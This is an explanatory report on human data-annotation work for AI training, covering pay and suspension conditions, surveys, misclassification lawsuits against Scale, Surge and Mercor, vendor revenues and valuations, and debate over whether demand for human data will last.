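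A vendor can also move work to another country. By the end of 2022 Joe was hearing that tasks were going to Nepal, India and the Philippines. Some Kenyans followed the tasks by renting proxy servers and buying fake identity documents, and Victor earned double the Kenyan rate by appearing to be in Malaysia. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, a law firm suing Mercor, contrasts data vendors with Uber, whose drivers have to be in the city where they work and can campaign for rules there. A data vendor faced with such a campaign can recruit somewhere cheaper. Work is less likely to move if it requires knowledge of a particular place, such as explaining the humour of North American teenagers.

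### What surveys add

An American survey found many of the same conditions at other companies. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity questioned 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results that September. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they received pay for such time. Someone on the median wage who also waited eight unpaid hours would really be earning

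(29 × $15) / (29 + 8) = $11.76 an hour

Some workers also lost pay while they were working. A worker at Telus, a vendor that supplies raters to Google, said that if the official estimate for a video review was five minutes, a review that took ten still earned five minutes' pay. A former worker on Outlier, another of Scale's platforms, had two hours to make a model fail and got nothing if it didn't. 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said the explanation for keeping the reasons for suspensions secret is that they would help scammers. That concern has some basis, since the Kenyan annotator who used ChatGPT for his ratings told Dzieza that he also ran several accounts in several countries. But the secrecy leaves honest workers with no way to correct a mistake. One Outlier worker regained access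 after three months only because a manager stepped in.

Most of the people in this survey were employees, unlike Mercor's contractors. Part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour and contractors $20.50, though contractors have to cover more of their own taxes and benefits. Employee status alone would therefore not make the work well paid or steady. It does seem to help workers get paid for training, since 56% of contractors had done unpaid training, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

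AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questionnaire on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. Recruiting this way probably attracts people with grievances, as Dzieza's interviews do, so the survey's agreement with his reporting is weaker confirmation than it first appears. The survey report also gives the share of contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another, and describes 31% as "nearly a quarter". *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) is probably skewed further toward people with grievances, because it concerns workers who had lost their jobs and were taking legal action. However, it doesn't rely only on memory, because it also uses records that workers obtained by exercising their data rights.

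These dismissed workers still objected to the conditions, not the work itself. The American respondents also had reasons to stay. They valued working from home and choosing their hours, and 34% reported a disability. One said that some colleagues "have a condition or disability where they need this job".

The researcher Ter Hoeven and her team avoided recruiting through unions by offering a short questionnaire as a paid task on European platforms, according to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*. More than 5,000 people completed it, and many were highly educated but had limited access to other jobs, such as migrants and people caring for relatives. This method reaches contented workers as well as angry ones, but it misses anyone the platform has already removed. Another study, summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, did not aim for a representative sample either. It found that about 60% of workers did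 such tasks on top of other work, so they lose some extra income when no tasks are available. In the American survey, 45% had no other job.

### The lawsuits

Workers have sued Scale, Surge and Mercor for misclassification, which means treating people who are legally employees as independent contractors. The case against Scale has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former worker, filed it in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleges that Scale recruited people for Outlier with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then reduced or refused payment when a task ran past its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleges that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice.

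Under California law a worker counts as an employee unless the company can prove three things, which lawyers call the ABC test:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control in doing the work.
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: the worker has an independent business or trade of the same kind.

A company loses if it fails any one of the test's three points. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* explains that McKinney's complaint concentrates on the first two. Time limits and screenshots suggest control, and a company that sells labelled data will struggle to argue that labelling is outside its usual business. The test also weakens Mercor's reply about project work, because the length of a job is not one of the three points and someone hired for a week can still be an employee.

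Scale disputed the claims and agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. The court has given preliminary approval but must still hold a final hearing on whether the deal is fair. The settlement covers everyone who did this work for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel, which represents workers in such cases, takes the settlement as a sign of how hard it is for companies like Scale to pass the ABC test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and no judge has decided whether these annotators were employees.

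Chloe Agape filed another suit against Scale in May 2025. She was first a contractor, then an hourly employee and then a salaried one, and says she did similar work in all three positions, according to Gazetteer SF. If she is right, Scale will struggle to argue that the nature of the work made her a contractor. On the day she filed, the federal Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale.

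Surge faces a similar misclassification suit, though in March 2026 Dzieza reported a settlement only in Scale's case. By then, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months. In one, a man says that he accepted a project without knowing he would have to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing access to the platform if he gave it up. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Mercor also faces at least seven class actions over a data breach, but those concern workers' personal data, not their employment status.

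Another misclassification suit, filed in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026, covers more than 30,000 people (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private decision-maker usually hears one worker's claim at a time, behind closed doors (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If the judge agrees, the other workers would probably have to bring their own claims.

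## Will the demand for human data work last, and who profits from it?

In 2023 Dzieza argued that annotation "is never really finished". Many engineers regard it as a temporary nuisance, gathering labels as cheaply as they can and expecting not to need the annotators once the model is trained. But models tend to fail on cases that their training data barely covers, and as more people use them for legal or medical advice, more of these cases turn up and someone has to resolve them. Some of this work is routine upkeep, such as identifying corn for autonomous tractors that fail to recognise it or labelling new food packaging for smart refrigerators. Dzieza added that whenever AI had made one kind of annotation obsolete, demand for more sophisticated kinds had gone up. This pattern held up to 2023, but it could stop.

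Early that year, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale, predicted on Twitter that AI labs would soon spend as many billions of dollars on human data as on computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that the need for data would fall as AI improved. Each man's prediction suited his own company, since Scale sold human data and OpenAI bought it.

### Replacing raters with AI

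The best support for Altman's view in 2023 was AI feedback. Another language model does Anna's job of choosing between two answers, guided by a written principle such as "prefer the answer that gives less help to a criminal". The rest of the training can stay the same. People still have to write the principles and check that the model applies them sensibly, but they no longer judge every pair. Dzieza covers this in only one sentence, noting that Anthropic, Meta and others had used AI to drastically reduce human annotation.

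AI feedback saves a lot of money. Basic preferences like Anna's sold for about $1 each in 2023, and expert ratings could cost $50 or more. At those prices, the 60,000 comparisons in Ziegler's study would cost about $60,000 from ordinary raters and at least $3 million from experts. But as with the Kenyan annotator's ChatGPT ratings, the reward model learns the judging model's mistakes, so AI feedback is most useful for qualities that the judging model already recognises well.

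With rubrics, people write the criteria and a model can do the marking. In a medical benchmark from OpenAI, a question about an unresponsive neighbour has 19 criteria, including checking for a pulse and finding a defibrillator. Using rubrics takes far less human time per answer, but the total hours can still be enormous. People in the industry told Dzieza and Field that labs were ordering tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for each training run, and that one rubric often took ten hours or more. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours of professional work, or $50 million in wages at $50 an hour.

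### How recruiters became data vendors

Mercor, which Brendan Foody started with two school friends, moved from recruiting into this business almost by accident. In early 2024 Scale asked it for 1,200 engineers, because AI developers wanted to teach their chatbots to code. When some recruits complained that they had not been paid, Foody decided to sell to the developers directly. By September 2025 Mercor was bringing in revenue at a rate of $500 million a year. The next month investors valued it at $10 billion.

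Surge grew more quietly. Edwin Chen funded the company himself after finding that the data he had bought while working at Google, Twitter and Facebook was full of errors. He still owned about 75% of Surge in 2025. The company reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, ahead of Scale's $870 million.

Handshake had run a job site for students and graduates for a decade when it began selling training data in early 2025, so it already had 20 million alumni to recruit from. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired Wang. Rival labs no longer trusted Scale to be neutral and took their business elsewhere, and demand at Handshake tripled overnight. By November, its data business was on course for $150 million a year, more than the original job site.

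Scale recovered some of these customers and told Dzieza and Field that its data business had grown every month since the deal. But the episode showed how quickly a vendor can lose its main buyers. Appen, an Australian vendor, once got 80% of its revenue from five technology companies. Its market value fell from $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by the end of 2025.

### Who makes the money

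Dzieza and Field wrote in December 2025 that AI developers had yet to find a way to make money from AI, while the vendors were "some of the only AI companies turning a profit". The newsroom went further in its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, calling Mercor and Handshake "arguably the only businesses making real money from AI". That is wrong, because Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made a net profit of about $73 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. This is about seven times Dzieza and Field's rough estimate of $10 billion for everything AI developers spent on training data in 2025. Dzieza and Field's own claim doesn't rule out Nvidia, and they compare the vendors to it, as sellers of picks and shovels in a gold rush. Their statement about the developers describes 2025 and may not remain true.

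Their evidence on the vendors is mostly about revenue. They report that Surge had been profitable since its launch and that Mercor made a modest profit in its first months as a recruiter, but they give no profit figure for any vendor. A financial document obtained by the news site The Information shows that revenue can be much larger than profit. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), who summarised the document in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, which left roughly $200 million for salaries, offices, computing and any profit. A good part of that goes on computing, since Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Some of the computing money presumably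 goes back to the developers who are Mercor's customers.

As a group, the contractors receive most of Mercor's revenue, which was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026. Their two-thirds share is about $3.7 million a day, or roughly $850 a week for each of the 30,000 people Mercor said worked for it each week. This average is rough because the 30,000 figure dates from March and may have grown since, and because a few specialists earn many times what video taggers do.

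The largest individual gains have gone to the owners. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Forbes estimates that each of the three founders holds 21% of the company, a stake worth $4.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor's $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder's Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). Most of that wealth depends on what investors expect Mercor to earn later, so the founders would lose much of it if the labs stopped buying.

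### What the spending suggests about AI

Dzieza and Field see the vendors' valuations as a possible sign of a bubble, but also as a bet on how AI will develop. A generally intelligent system that has learned mathematics and accounting should be able to do someone's taxes without new training data on tax law. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told them that if the labs were right about this, the need for human data would fall as performance rose, but he saw the opposite happening. He expected companies to keep buying data for each task they wanted to automate, which would make AI a "normal technology" like the steam engine or the internet. Foody, who would benefit greatly from being right, agreed that reinforcement learning "has a limited generalization radius", meaning that practice at one task improves a model only at fairly similar ones.

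Kang has also argued that human data probably costs more than computing when developers train the most advanced models. If so, Wang was partly right, although developers also need a lot of computing to run experiments and serve their users. Altman set no date for his prediction, but it had not come true by the end of 2025, since models had improved and spending on data had risen.

Rising spending is weak evidence that models cannot generalise. A lab with billions of dollars and close rivals might buy data for a small or temporary advantage, even if its models would have picked up the skill a year later. The linguist who ran out of questions that stumped the model is evidence that models can generalise. It seems unlikely that annotators had written examples for every obscure language he tried. The model had probably learned a general skill of searching the literature, which would have made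 his knowledge of particular languages worth much less to the lab.

### The market in late 2026

Demand for expert work was still growing a year after *Feeding the machine*. Mercor's annualised revenue had quadrupled in nine months, and the company expected it to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In May 2023, Scale had offered $45 an hour for legal work. An advertised rate for scarce specialists is a poor guide to ordinary pay, but recruiters would be unlikely to offer $400 an hour if the labs no longer needed experts.

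Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, which was at the bottom of the market, on 30 September 2026. Kauffman (2026), who used to work on the site full time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it supplied the labels for ImageNet and that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up. Amazon said only that it had made the decision "following an assessment". On 30 July it had stopped accepting new customers for two other services that use human reviewers, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

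The closure doesn't show that AI has made simple labelling unnecessary. Krista Pawloski, who started tagging photographs on the site in 2008, writes in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that Amazon had been withdrawing for years while Outlier, Mercor, Prolific and others took its share of the market. Some of the work therefore moved, but the workers could not always follow it, because some of the new jobs require qualifications they lack, such as a medical degree.

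Chinese buyers show the clearest signs of caution. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), model developers in China have started calculating what they gain from each purchase and blacklisting suppliers whose data is poor. They use ablation tests, training a model with and without one vendor's data and comparing the results. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) illustrates the risk they face with a 5-million-yuan order that passed through many layers of subcontractors, until each item paid as little as 1.5 yuan. Only the first 5% of the labels were done carefully, and the rest were padding.

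These buyers are rejecting bad data, which doesn't mean they need less data. According to the same reports, some records of people doing complex office tasks sell for about 10,000 yuan each. Still, investors may be expecting far more spending than customers' budgets support. Huxiu puts Chinese developers' core budget for advanced data at no more than about two billion yuan, or roughly $300 million. UniPat, a vendor less than a year old, was reportedly seeking a valuation of $2.5 billion.

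Mercor's customers are concentrated too. About 91% of its revenue in early 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not returned by July. Because Meta had lost trust in one supplier, the suspension is weak evidence about how much data it wants. Mercor now sells to banks and other large businesses, and predicts that foundation-model companies will account for less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It also plans to open an office in Asia and sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

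### A growing industry with short jobs

Even if total demand keeps rising, any one job can disappear quickly. Suppose a lab buys data in ten fields one year and in twelve different fields the next. The market has grown by 20%, but everyone from the first ten fields is out of work unless they can do something else. This is roughly what happened to the linguist. The model became harder to stump for him and his colleagues at the same time, and the project ended. He then saw openings only for medical experts, teachers and human-resources managers, and had been without work for five months when Dzieza described his case. Dzieza concludes that a gig lasts only until the model can imitate the worker.

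Human data work may still have many fields to expand into. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task with at least five prompts in the AI benchmarks it examined. The figures were 29 of 36 for computing and mathematics, but 9 of 62 for education and libraries. Mercor sells benchmarks and training data, so it has an interest in finding gaps. Models may also already do some tasks well in occupations without benchmarks, where nobody has measured them.

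Foody writes that Mercor has "more than five million experts in our network". If around 30,000 of them work in a given week, that is fewer than one in 150. A few people may get steadier positions. Huxiu reports that Handshake employs about 800 experts full time.

### What happens to other jobs

In his 2023 forecast, which covered more than annotation, Dzieza doubted that AI would simply take over the dull tasks and leave people with the interesting ones. The telephone and the typewriter ended the work of carrying messages and copying by hand, but they created so much correspondence that companies needed offices full of clerks and typists. In the same way, he wrote, people might keep their jobs but find them "more alien, more isolating, more tedious".

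Erik Duhaime, whose company Centaur Labs sells medical annotations, told Dzieza that he expected AI to divide radiology into smaller tasks, a change he compared to the move from craft work to the assembly line. In his example, an AI system might spot cancer, but only in one type of image from one type of machine. One person would have to check that it was receiving the right images, and another might check its findings before a second AI wrote a report for a third person. His view differed from the prediction of some prominent engineers that AI would replace radiologists, and from the description of AI as a radiologist's tool, which became common when that did not happen.

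This example is hypothetical and depends on each AI system being narrow. A person checks the type of image because the cancer detector can't. A general model that recognised the image, found the tumour and wrote the report would need fewer people between the steps, though a hospital might still want a doctor to take responsibility for the result.

The people in Dzieza's 2026 article fit only half of his forecast. Their new work is isolating and often tedious, but most of them took it after losing their old work. The company behind Chris's television show began drafting episodes with ChatGPT, a chatbot replaced Ernest as a tutor, and Lindsay lost 85% of her design work in a year. Dzieza found them because they were training AI, so we can't tell from their stories how many other writers or designers kept their jobs.

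Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist, compared data workers to weavers before the industrial revolution. Weavers were self-employed and controlled their own time. When machines arrived, they had to take factory jobs with longer hours, lower pay and close supervision, until unions and regulation set limits. He argues that the machines took work away and also made possible a new way of organising it, which gave the factory owners all the power.

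Acemoglu fears that data could cause a similar decline in whole professions. Suppose a lab needs one good set of rubrics for tenancy law. Any of a thousand lawyers could write it, and once one has sold it the others have little left to sell, so each has a reason to undercut the rest. He therefore suggests "unionlike organizations" with some form of collective ownership of data, so that companies cannot play the sellers off against each other. Such an organisation might license its members' work at a fixed price, much as music societies license songs.

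The proposal would be hard to carry out. Nobody owns the rules of tenancy law, and a lab could hire lawyers who had not joined. In the United States, independent contractors who agree on prices can also break antitrust law, which may be one reason Acemoglu says a data economy needs new legal infrastructure. The proposal would work best for knowledge that few people have, but those people can already bargain fairly well.

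A more basic objection is that capable models could remove the human role altogether. If a model is better than any lawyer at both doing legal work and judging it, a lawyer's rubric can only hold it back. Chen told Dzieza in 2023 that people would always have to monitor AI unless models became better than humans at everything, "in which case, you reach your utopia and who cares?" Acemoglu's weavers are one answer to that question, since people with nothing left to sell would depend on whoever owned the models.

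AI developers would still have to learn what people want, but they wouldn't need to hire anyone to do so. The makers of the coding tool Cursor have noted that using it produces the kind of training data that labs pay for. Simulated software may also replace some human feedback. Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that builds such software, in July 2026.

Mercor's revenue and the $400 lawyers show that this point had not arrived by late 2026. They are poor evidence of how far away it is, because labs might pay the most for expert knowledge just before they stop needing it to train their models.
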